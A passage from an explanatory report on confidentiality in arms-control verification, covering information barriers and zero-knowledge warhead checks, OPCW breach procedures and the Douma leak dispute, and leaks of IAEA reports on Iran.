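In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and British specialists played the inspectors. This let Norwegians practise protecting secrets without handling real ones. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium in the imaginary weapon.

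The inspectors followed the object through each stage of dismantlement. They used a jointly designed information barrier, which measured gamma rays and used a light to show whether a closed container held the cobalt. They also needed seals and careful records, because a green light confirmed the contents only at the moment of measurement, and the host could otherwise have swapped the container later without the inspectors knowing.

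The team wanted a barrier simple and cheap enough to produce in several copies, so that each country could examine some of them. Later prototypes were meant to recognise weapons-grade plutonium. The work produced a practical procedure and showed how two countries could design equipment together. However, Britain and Norway are close allies, and cobalt's strong, simple signal is much easier to recognise than that of plutonium inside a weapon.

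Checking attributes also has a weakness that better engineering can't remove. Any lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass gets a green light, so a state could present one and keep the warhead.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Inspectors could close this gap by comparing each object with a warhead they already believe to be genuine. But somebody would then have to store a detailed measurement of that warhead, and the record would be among the host's most dangerous secrets.

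In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording such a measurement. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their design sends a beam of high-energy neutrons through the object into a grid of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside.

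The host prevents this by preloading each detector with counts that form the negative of the image. Suppose an average of 3,000 neutrons should reach one detector behind a genuine warhead, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 10,000. The host secretly preloads about 7,000. If the object is genuine, this detector and all the others end up at about 10,000, and the inspector sees a uniform field. If *N* is the agreed total, *t* the expected count for the genuine warhead and *s* the count for the object under test, the result is *N* − *t* + *s*, which equals *N* only when *s* = *t*.

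Neutron counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the average. A genuine warhead would therefore give a total of 10,000, plus or minus about 100. A fake that let through 3,600 neutrons would give 10,600, far outside that range. The host has to vary the preloads at random in the same way. If it always loaded exactly 7,000, the totals would vary by only about 55, the square root of 3,000, and an inspector with enough measurements could work out the secret number from the variation.

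A dishonest host might prepare the negative of a fake instead. To prevent this, the host supplies two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A set made to match the fake will not match the real warhead. The host has a one-in-two chance of getting away with this in one round, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance over ten rounds with new detectors each time.

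The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations of an unclassified object made of rings of metal and other materials. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported a physical experiment that compared arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. They used detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The system distinguished different arrangements, and matching ones gave the expected uniform result. The detectors contained no electronics that could store or transmit a secret.

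The experiment confirmed the principle, but on simple objects that contained no nuclear material. In a real inspection, the inspectors would need a reference warhead that they knew was genuine, perhaps one they chose at random from a missile on duty. An honest host would also have to position each warhead very precisely, because the result shows any difference between the object and the reference. If a genuine warhead were slightly out of place, the inspectors might see the outlines of its parts.

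### Trust in the equipment

Every information barrier has to pass two checks. In certification, the host makes sure that the device has no hidden memory or transmitter that could give away the secret. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that the device does not turn on the green light for a fake.

Each side would like to be the last to handle the device. If the inspectors bring it, the host will want to take it apart before it goes near a warhead, and could alter it while doing so. If the host supplies it, the inspectors will want to take it apart afterwards, but by then it may contain secret data, so the host will not let it leave. The barrier also makes faults harder to spot, because inspectors see only a green light, right or wrong, and not the full spectrum in which an analyst could notice something odd.

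Random selection helps with this too. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it. The host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and dismantle a sound one. If the inspectors dismantle three, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they opened it. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so they could miss a few extra ones.

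Simpler electronics make such tampering harder to hide. Moritz Kütt and Glaser built a prototype barrier that runs on a 1970s processor of the type used in the Apple II. The processor is so old that nobody could have designed it with warhead inspections in mind, and it has few enough parts for experts to examine thoroughly.

The OPCW has a milder version of the problem. Its inspectors bring their own instrument. Before each trip, the OPCW's laboratory tests it and the OPCW's internal auditors certify it. Member states approved the list of permitted equipment in 1997. The host can watch the analysis and keep the disk. Inspectors may also watch a plant's staff analyse a sample on the plant's own equipment, but they would find it hard to verify that the equipment's software works properly. In its early years, the OPCW routinely relied on this method only at sites destroying chemical weapons,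 where the main task was to confirm a chemical that the state had already declared.

Distrust of equipment has also disrupted nuclear inspections. In June 2021 an attack damaged IAEA cameras at a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran suspected that the attackers had used the cameras, and for months it refused to let the Agency replace them. In December the Agency let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera in front of its inspectors, and Iran then accepted new ones. But Iran kept the recordings, so the Agency could not see what the new cameras had filmed.

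### From demonstration to routine use

Restricted chemical analysis was slow to become routine. By the Convention's first review conference in 2003, the OPCW had used its approved analytical equipment in only one industry inspection. Cost was one reason. Parshall and colleagues observed that inspectors could nearly always satisfy themselves by looking at the plant and its records. By July 2014 the OPCW had completed 68 sampling missions at Schedule 2 sites. The IAEA routinely uses coded samples, signed camera data and seals.

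No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that US–Russian treaties limited weapons that were ready for use, and that inspectors checked the two countries' declarations mostly with simple measurements. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared to be non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. This is much easier than proving that an object is a warhead, because a non-nuclear object should give the detector almost nothing to measure.

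Politics probably explains the difference in use as much as technology does. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors a right to take samples, so the OPCW needed an instrument that companies would tolerate. The warhead barriers were designed without such a treaty. Baker recommends developing secret-protecting inspection methods before an AI agreement depends on them. The nuclear work suggests starting early, since the Russian prototype was demonstrated 13 years after the Trilateral Initiative began.

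## Breaches and disputes at the OPCW

Part IX of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality sets out what happens when information leaks despite the labels, covers and restricted instruments. It seems written mainly for the leak that states feared in the 1990s, an inspector or official passing on a factory's or an army's secret. The OPCW's best-known breach instead involved documents about its own investigation of a chemical attack in Syria, and the Syrian government, whose territory the inspectors had visited, wanted to see more of them.

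### What counts as a breach

Under the OPCW's policy, a breach of confidentiality includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to any person, government or private body, "regardless of the intention or the consequences". An inspector who mentions a plant's output to a friend commits a breach even if the disclosure does no harm.

Under the policy, an employee who ignores the handling procedures and so creates a clear risk of disclosure has also violated the duty to protect information, even if nothing leaks. For example, leaving a plant's site plan on a train would be a violation even if it were returned unopened.

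States have good reason to want such a broad definition, because they can rarely show what a rival did with a stolen diagram. But under this definition, motive does not affect whether a disclosure is a breach. Part IX contains no exception for an employee who discloses a document because superiors seem to be hiding something. The Director-General considers motive only later, when assessing how serious the breach was.

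### From suspicion to report

The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, which means facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The Director-General must also investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach, however weak the allegation. The state should make the allegation in writing and, if possible, say what information leaked, when and where, and what damage it expects.

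A preliminary review then establishes whether there is a prima facie case. An allegation passes this test if a reasonable person who believed the evidence offered for it could find that somebody had broken the rules. Suppose the British government complains that a competitor has the imaginary pesticide factory's process diagram. The complaint would easily pass if it included a photograph of the competitor's copy showing an OPCW registration number. If the only evidence were that the competitor had launched a similar product, the complaint would probably fail, and the Director-General could close the case.

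If there is a case to investigate and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. Investigators can examine the OPCW's records, interview staff in confidence, consult the firm if its government nominates it, and ask other governments how they have handled their copies. Staff must provide any relevant facts, but nobody may coerce them.

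Meanwhile, the Director-General can take a suspected employee off certain work, cut off their access to files, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. The employee should receive a registered letter that gives the reasons and explains any way to challenge the decision. The Director-General has much less power over a suspected state, because immediate action against it needs a decision by the Executive Council, where that state may have a seat.

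The investigation produces two versions of a report. The full version sets out the facts in detail. It stays confidential and should go only to the people and states directly involved, including any accused employee and the state that complained. A second version leaves out the confidential material and irrelevant private details, and any member state may ask for it. If the investigators find a breach, they grade its severity in the report by whether it was deliberate, which obligations it violated, how much damage it did or could do, and whether anyone gained from it. If they find none, the report should exonerate the accused.

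The Director-General therefore runs the system that failed, directs the investigation into the failure, and decides the penalty. A senior colleague can carry out the investigation, but that person also works for the Director-General. A state that complained and disagrees with the result can ask for a hearing before the Confidentiality Commission, a body outside the Secretariat. An accused employee has no such right and can only appeal against the penalty as an employment matter.

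### Penalties

| Who is responsible | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Serving employee | Disciplinary measures under the staff rules, depending on the severity of the breach and the person's share of responsibility |
| Former employee | Written censure, a bar on working for the OPCW again, or loss of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund |
| Member state | A duty to explain how it handled the information and to take "appropriate legal action"; the Director-General may also take the matter to the Executive Council |
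| Private person or firm | Legal action by the state that has jurisdiction |

The penalties for former employees have little effect on anyone who has already withdrawn their savings and does not want to come back. The Director-General can impose them quickly, without first consulting the OPCW's Joint Disciplinary Committee. Part IX sets no fine or loss of rights for a member state that leaks.

### Immunity and liability

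Staff of international organisations usually have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits over their official work. Without it, a government that disliked an inspector's findings could arrest the inspector. But immunity also protects an inspector who sells what he saw, and it can continue after he leaves the organisation.

The Confidentiality Annex allows the Director-General to waive an employee's immunity after a serious breach. The OPCW's confidentiality policy also requires that an investigation has established who was responsible and that somebody has suffered damage. The Director-General should consult confidentially about which country's courts could take the case, and the employee may be able to appeal against the waiver.

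Even after a waiver, a prosecutor needs a law that the inspector has broken and a court that can try the case. If an inspector stole the English factory's catalyst recipe and then moved abroad, the new country might have no law against disclosing chemical weapons inspection data. Under the policy, states "should" bring proceedings after a waiver, but each decides whether its own law applies. If the new country were outside the Convention, the Director-General could only ask the Council or the Conference for permission to encourage it to act.

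The Annex also states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by members of its Secretariat. The pesticide firm could therefore recover nothing from the organisation and would have to sue the inspector, who probably could not pay for a ruined product line.

A practical argument for this clause is that a single claim over a valuable industrial process could exceed the OPCW's annual budget. But the clause puts the whole financial risk on the firm, which has no control over how staff in The Hague behave. A firm that understood this would rely less on the OPCW's promises and more on keeping inspectors from seeing its recipe.

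### The Confidentiality Commission

The Annex created the Confidentiality Commission for disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. It has 20 seats, four for each of the Convention's five regions. According to the OPCW's website, the Conference appoints members for two-year terms, and nobody may serve more than three in a row. Members have backgrounds in fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, military security and international law, and do not represent their governments. The Conference appointed 19 members, including a Russian and a Ukrainian, for the term from May 2023 to April 2025.

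The Conference can also refer other confidentiality disputes to the Commission, and two states can choose it to settle a dispute between them. Firms and individuals can't bring a case, so if the British government decided that the pesticide factory's loss was not worth a diplomatic argument, the firm could not go to the Commission itself.

The procedure favours compromise. According to the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022), the chair must offer mediation within 21 days after the other side receives the statement of defence. If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to find facts or attempt conciliation, and must issue its final report within 30 days after the hearing ends. In the report, the Commission states whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, and how much damage it caused, and recommends a remedy.

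Neither side has to accept the recommendations. The Commission can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to arbitration. A state with a complaint against the OPCW itself may therefore get no remedy, even if the Commission agrees with it.

The Commission has probably never heard a real dispute. OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission*, an official list of the Commission's documents, contains rules and early meeting reports but no findings in any case. That is weak evidence, since the list also leaves out the annual reports written after 1998. The 2022 amendments to the Commission's rules are stronger evidence. They only corrected references in five rules to paragraphs of the Policy on Confidentiality, whose numbers had changed when the Conference revised the Policy in 2017. A tribunal with cases to decide would surely have noticed in less than five years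 that its rules on mediation cited the wrong paragraphs.

The Confidentiality Commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). States may have had no serious complaints. They may also prefer to complain quietly, because a formal dispute would reveal to 20 more people that the state has a secret worth fighting over.

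### The Douma disclosures

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syria later that month. Syria and Russia said that rescue workers had staged the attack. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but the team's job did not include identifying who had used them.

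The mission published an interim report in July 2018 and a final report on 1 March 2019. In the final report, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group in Britain that disputed the Syrian government's responsibility for chemical attacks, published a 15-page engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma, one on a bed under a hole in the roof and the other on a balcony. He concluded that they were more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

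Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is highly critical of both inspectors, describes how Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had left the OPCW in August 2018, spoke to an invited panel in Brussels in October 2019 under the name "Alex". He told the panel that managers had manipulated the evidence to reach a conclusion they had already chosen. Whelan had written most of the first draft of the mission's report, which ran to more than 100 pages. The OPCW had published parts of it as a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. From late November, WikiLeaks published ten more internal documents about the investigation over several weeks.

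### Inspectors A and B

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened a breach investigation in July 2019. The Deputy Director-General led it with help from two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing to States*). They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to the two suspects as Inspector A and Inspector B, although many people already knew they were Henderson and Whelan. Neither gave evidence. Henderson did not respond to an invitation to review the draft report, and Whelan set conditions for reviewing it that the OPCW considered inconsistent with its procedures.

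According to the report, the mission's team leader told Henderson in July 2018 to stop contacting outside companies about the cylinders. From August he nevertheless worked with professors at a university, who believed the OPCW had officially engaged them. More than a month later, a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction gave him written permission. Henderson promised to give the university only open-source material. The USB drive he gave the professors contained documents and images that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected. He also exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

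The findings on Whelan were narrower. After he left the OPCW, he continued to approach its staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, including some who had no need to know it. He also knew of Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, although Henderson finished it more than five months after Whelan left.

The investigators considered these breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious, but they did not have enough evidence to conclude that either man had given the assessment to the website. The published report does not discuss the WikiLeaks documents or the Brussels meeting. After about seven months, the OPCW had established that confidential information had reached some professors and colleagues, but it had not established who was responsible for the leak that prompted the investigation.

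The OPCW's access records were of limited use here because Henderson's assessment was a personal document that he had passed around himself, and he refused to say to whom. At least one government may also have had a copy. Al-Bab's *Questions of Confidentiality*, a book chapter about the affair, shows that several sentences in an April 2019 letter from Russia to the OPCW closely match Henderson's wording. Russia sent the letter more than two weeks before the website published his assessment. The similarity is an obvious lead, though not proof, and the investigation report does not mention it.

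The OPCW responded by introducing compulsory confidentiality training for the whole Secretariat, with a yearly declaration by each employee. It also began reviewing its code of conduct and confidentiality rules and comparing them with those of six other international organisations. Training helps with staff who forget the rules, but it would probably have made little difference to two former team leaders who had both signed secrecy agreements and, according to the OPCW, acted deliberately.

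### Questions from the inspected state

Syria objected that the OPCW had not taken the leaks seriously as evidence, not that they had revealed information about its territory. In April 2020 the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW asked in its *Note Verbal* (2020) why the investigation had not addressed what the documents said. It also asked why Henderson's consultation of professors was a breach when the OPCW's fact-finding mission had itself hired three outside engineering experts, and it requested redacted copies of their reports.

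The Secretariat replied that the investigation was meant to determine whether staff had violated their duty to protect information, not to assess the information itself. It said the mission had authorised the three experts and put protections in place, whereas Henderson had used a private email account without permission. It also said that the outside investigators had signed secrecy agreements and worked on encrypted laptops, and that the OPCW had kept all the evidence.

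These answers are consistent with the policy, which distinguishes a consultation from a leak by whether it was authorised, but they did not settle whether Henderson was right. The two sides also disagreed about his role. The Secretariat said that he had only supported the mission from its Damascus command post, while Syria cited an April 2018 OPCW notification that listed him as a member of the team visiting Douma.

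### The case for disclosure

Henderson addressed an informal meeting of the UN Security Council by recorded video in January 2020. As summarised by the United Nations (2020), he said he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. He complained that the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred" by the time of the interim report. According to Al-Bab, he called the final report "a complete turnaround" that did not make clear which new evidence had caused it. He also said that the senior official who authorised his work with the university was the head of the inspectorate.

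Whelan (2026) focuses on evidence missing from the final report. He writes that in June 2018 he and two colleagues met German toxicologists, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. The final report did not mention their opinion. He also writes that the levels of certain chlorinated chemicals in samples from the scene were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment.

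By his account, Whelan first tried to raise this inside the organisation. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and tried to arrange a meeting in April. In June he received a letter that addressed none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. He then emailed the two colleagues who had been with him in Germany. They passed the message to the Director-General's chief of cabinet, who told them Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of this reply years later, when the OPCW submitted it as evidence in his legal case against the organisation.

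His supporters argue that this history justified going public. ScheerPost (2026) reports that during the legal case the OPCW admitted withholding the toxicologists' opinion and the fact that it had consulted them. In his supporters' view, managers used confidentiality to hide an inconvenient finding on a question over which three governments had already gone to war, and an inspector who obeyed the rules would have taken part in the deception.

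Arias rejected this when he presented the investigation report. He described the two men as "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and said that they had acted on their own with incomplete information. The mission had done most of its analysis in its last seven months, after Henderson had stopped supporting it and around the time that Whelan left. Whelan had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published interim report. Arias said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards who was responsible, which the mission had no authority to consider. He had therefore passed it to the Investigation and Identification Team, a newer OPCW group set up to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

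Arias's point about incomplete information is a good reason to doubt the inspectors' conclusions, but a weaker reason for refusing to talk to them. If specialists the OPCW chose to consult thought that chlorine had not killed the victims, readers of the final report had an interest in knowing that, and in knowing the reasons for disagreeing with them. Whelan's missing evidence does not establish that the attack was staged, and his draft listed a non-chemical incident only as one possibility.

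The dissenting views did reach member states through Russia and Syria, which sent the OPCW written criticisms of the final report. Because Russia asked for its criticism to become an official document, the OPCW published a detailed reply. But an inspector's technical objection then depended on the two governments with the strongest interest in it. The OPCW's breach procedures give inspectors no better channel, because the Confidentiality Commission hears only disputes about leaks, and only when states bring them or the Conference refers them. An employee who believes that colleagues are misusing a classification has to complain to the Director-General.

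### The tribunal's ruling

Arias censured Whelan and barred him from working for the OPCW again. Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which handles employment disputes for the OPCW and many other international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025, but the ruling received almost no attention until April 2026.

The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded Whelan €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. Al-Bab adds that Whelan had originally asked for €350,000, and that the tribunal appears to have told the OPCW to withdraw the investigation report, which was still on its website in May 2026.

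The tribunal overturned the penalty because of how the OPCW had reached it. Whelan treats the ruling as a vindication, and it does vindicate him on how the OPCW treated him. It is also a serious embarrassment for the OPCW, whose report had promised to protect the inspectors' "due process rights". But the tribunal did not rule that Whelan had kept the information confidential or decide what happened at Douma.

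The ruling also exposes a weakness in Part IX, which lets the Director-General punish former staff without consulting the disciplinary committee. This is faster, but it removes a check that might have caught the mistake. In this case the procedure led to six years of litigation, and the OPCW eventually paid the person it had punished.

### What happened at Douma

Whether the inspectors broke the rules and whether Syrian forces used chlorine are separate questions, but people on both sides have treated an answer to one as an answer to the other. A stolen document can be accurate, and an inspector who is wrong about the science can still have a fair complaint about how managers treated him.

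The evidence that Henderson broke the rules is strong. If the USB drive held Highly Protected files, giving it to people not authorised to see them was a breach under the policy's definition, whatever his motive. The finding against Whelan is less secure, since he had no fair chance to answer the charges. Some of the people he contacted may also have known the information already, as the two colleagues from the trip to Germany did.

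The best evidence about the attack came later, in January 2023, when the Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. Trends MENA reports that the team investigated scenarios in which the attack was staged, as Syria and other states had suggested, but could not obtain any concrete information to support them. Syria said the report lacked scientific proof. The team had Henderson's assessment and several more years of work to draw on, so its conclusion deserves much more weight than a draft from 2018.

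Confidentiality made the OPCW's conclusion harder to defend. The mission kept its witnesses and outside experts anonymous to protect them from retaliation and pressure, and published only summaries of their evidence. When the OPCW refused to release the experts' reports, Russia suggested that the experts did not exist. In September 2020, Henderson complained to a second UN meeting that the only defence offered for the report was that people should trust anonymous experts. As Greco had feared, strict secrecy damaged public trust, because the OPCW could not show its best evidence to people who already doubted it.

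The Douma leaks mostly exposed the OPCW's own drafts, emails and arguments. No factory's process or military design is known to have leaked. The affair is therefore good evidence of how the OPCW behaves when its own staff decide that a secret should be made public, but it shows little about how well the organisation protects industrial secrets.

### When a member state discloses

A few days after the Douma attack, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential report from the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. The laboratory had analysed samples for the OPCW after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury. Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that BZ rather than a Novichok nerve agent had poisoned the Skripals.

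The OPCW soon explained that the BZ came from a control sample, which it had added to check the laboratory's work. Disclosing a fragment of a confidential report can mislead readers more than disclosing all of it or none of it, particularly if they don't know which samples are controls.

Part IX is poorly suited to such a case. Under it, a state is responsible if it discloses information that the OPCW gave it in confidence. According to Al-Bab, Russia obtained the Spiez report secretly, so it could argue that this rule did not apply. The procedures also do not cover cyber operations against the OPCW itself, such as the attempt that same month by four Russian intelligence officers to break into its wireless network from a neighbouring car park. Even if an investigation had found Russia responsible, the Director-General would have had to ask Russia to take legal action against its own officials,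 or take the matter to the Executive Council, where Russia had allies.

### The record of smaller breaches

The Director-General must include less dramatic breaches in an annual confidentiality report to the Conference. Under Part X of the policy, the report covers any reported loss of confidential information, any breach or alleged breach by staff, and how the Director-General responded. It also estimates how many confidential items the Secretariat received, produced, stored and shared, so member states can compare the number of failures with the amount of material. A missing notebook should therefore be reported, even if nobody outside the Secretariat ever learns which plant it described.

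The summary must not reveal the secret again, which limits how much a reader can learn from it. "One document lost" could refer to a routine letter or a complete site plan. The count also includes only the breaches that are detected. Copying a file leaves a record on the OPCW's computers, but an inspector could remember a process and describe it to a new employer without leaving one. That breach would enter the annual report only if the factory's owner recognised its process in somebody else's product and persuaded its government to complain.

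## Leaks and disputes at the IAEA

Restricted IAEA reports on Iran regularly reach the press. The Secretariat issues one before each quarterly meeting of the Board of Governors, and news agencies usually quote it the same day. Iran International's *IAEA says Iran ran undeclared nuclear program using unreported material* (2025) quoted the report of 31 May 2025 on the day the Agency issued it. The Associated Press did the same with the report of 12 November 2025, in a story that PBS News (2025) carried, and with three reports in 2026. Sentinel Colorado ran the February story, ABC News ran the June story as *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), and Newsday ran the November story as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which was online before noon in Vienna.

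These leaks mostly just reveal the reports early, because the Board tends to publish them itself. According to the IAEA (2026), the Board released the February report on 4 March, five days after the press had quoted it. It released the June report six days after the press had quoted it.

But Board members negotiate their resolutions in those few days, so early headlines can help one side. Cyprus Mail (2026) pointed out that Washington could use the February report to argue that Iran had not been open about its nuclear activities, at a time when President Trump had massed forces in the region. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The report probably did not help them choose targets, since the forces were already in place and mostly struck command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, but it may have made the attack easier to justify.

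Nobody has publicly identified who leaks the reports. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure on the Agency. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he considered the early leaks a "structural and intentional flaw". Calling the flaw structural is easy to defend, because by Iran's count more than 1,000 people can open the reports on GovAtom, the Agency's website for governments. The claim of intent is harder to defend, because although governments that want the Board to censure Iran benefit from early coverage, that doesn't show that they supplied the documents.

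### Iran's complaints in 2005 and 2021

Iran has objected to the leaks for more than twenty years. The IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (INFCIRC/657, 2005) contains an early complaint, which Iran quoted again in 2021. Iran asked the Director General to make every effort to protect confidential information, particularly when preparing reports for the Board, and to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". It added that Western media had always released the reports before the Board met.

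A leak in December 2020 revived the complaint. Reuters reported from a confidential IAEA report that Iran planned to install three more cascades of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, publicly urged the Agency to keep safeguards information confidential, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). He then told Iranian television that Iran would soon take legal action, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. This leak was an awkward one for Iran to protest, because its 2015 nuclear agreement with the major powers allowed only an older type of centrifuge in that plant, so the other parties had a strong claim to know what the report contained.

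Two months later Gharibabadi sent the IAEA a 20-page letter, which it circulated as INFCIRC/954. Iran's complaints went well beyond the press. Iran objected that reports gave amounts of nuclear material to the gram and described how facilities were built and run, and that officials revealed still more in informal technical briefings. It also objected to the IAEA sending reports through GovAtom to governments outside the Board. It claimed that the UN Security Council, which receives some reports at the same time as the Board, released them before the Board had decided to release them. It argued that the Board could not lawfully publish a report about Iran without Iran's consent.

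Iran also accused former officials of breaking their duty of silence. It named only Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, and asked the Agency to investigate him and to find out whether former officials could still open GovAtom. But it did not identify anything confidential that he had disclosed. The staff rule covers only information that is not yet public, so a retired inspector can discuss a report already in the newspapers. The regular leaks make such an accusation harder to prove, because a former official could have learned the same fact in his old job or from the press.

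The letter ends with 13 requests. Iran asked the Agency to stamp its reports "confidential", send them only to Board members, and let an Iranian delegation see how it protected Iran's files. Iran also asked for a confidentiality commission, like the OPCW's, to monitor how the Agency protected information, settle disputes and recommend improvements.

### What the safeguards agreement allows

Iran's objection to the amount of detail is the weakest of these complaints, because the Agency may tell the Board whatever its responsibilities require, and the Board has asked for a lot. In November 2024 the Board requested a comprehensive assessment, including "a full account of Iran's cooperation", based on all available information, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

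In the 2021 letter, Iran pointed to an annex to its agreement under which the Agency may publish a list of facilities and the types of nuclear material, with amounts in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives an estimate of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about 440.9 × 0.6² = 159 effective kilograms. About 63 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, close to the level that power reactors use, would give the same figure. A government that saw only the summary could not tell which of these Iran had, although the 60% uranium is a short step from weapons grade.

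Other governments therefore need real quantities to judge whether Iran is complying. The same report also shows them that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown by 32.3 kg since the previous report. Iran has a better argument against including some of the engineering details. For example, the report describes Iran's plan to replace the centrifuges in six cascades in one of the two units at the Fordow enrichment plant. Most Board members could probably have voted just as well knowing only that Iran planned to increase the plant's capacity.

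The complaint about distribution is also reasonable, since the agreement mentions only the Board. The best reply is that Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute requires the Board to report a state's non-compliance to all members and to the United Nations, and the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025. That entitles other members to hear about the violation, but it is a weak justification for sending them every quarterly report.

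Iran's strongest complaint is about publication, because the agreement requires its consent even for summaries, and a full report that quotes Iran's letters goes further than a summary. The Agency circulated the 2021 letter without a reply, and the Board has continued to publish the reports. The agreement makes no exception for states under suspicion. Defenders of publication can make a good argument for changing that rule, since such a state would never consent to publishing the evidence against it.

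Iran does not always wait for permission to disclose restricted information either. In June 2025 it sent the Agency a long public rebuttal, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which quoted detailed figures from the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The Agency normally restricts that report. Iran used the figures to show how much inspection it accepted, but some of them covered inspections in all 32 states without an Additional Protocol in force. Like the governments it accuses, Iran wanted the public to see the parts of a restricted report that helped it.

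### Agency documents in Iranian hands

In the report of 31 May 2025, the Agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential Agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies Iran's nuclear programme, adds that the documents included questions the Agency intended to ask in coming inspections.

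An inspected state that knows the inspectors' questions in advance can prepare its answers, move equipment or clean a building. The Agency's secrecy therefore protects its inspections as well as the inspected state. The OPCW classifies its inspection plans for the same reason.

Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told reporters in June that the episode dated back a few years and that the Agency had established it "with all clarity". When a reporter asked whether the papers were originally Iranian ones that Israel had seized and passed to the Agency, Grossi said they were not. He explained that the Agency receives documents from member states and also writes its own assessments.

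Iran called the accusation slander, complained that the Agency had presented no proof, and demanded a retraction. Its rebuttal did not offer another explanation of the evidence. The Agency has not published that evidence or explained how Iran got the documents, perhaps because doing so would reveal how the Agency found out. The Agency made the accusation formally to 35 governments, which gives it more weight than an anonymous claim to a newspaper, but nobody outside the Agency and any governments it has briefed can check it.

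At about the same time, Iran said it had seized documents about Israel's nuclear programme. Grossi said this material "seems to refer" to Israel's Soreq research centre, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. His remark was about Israeli information, so it neither supported nor weakened the separate accusation about the Agency's files.

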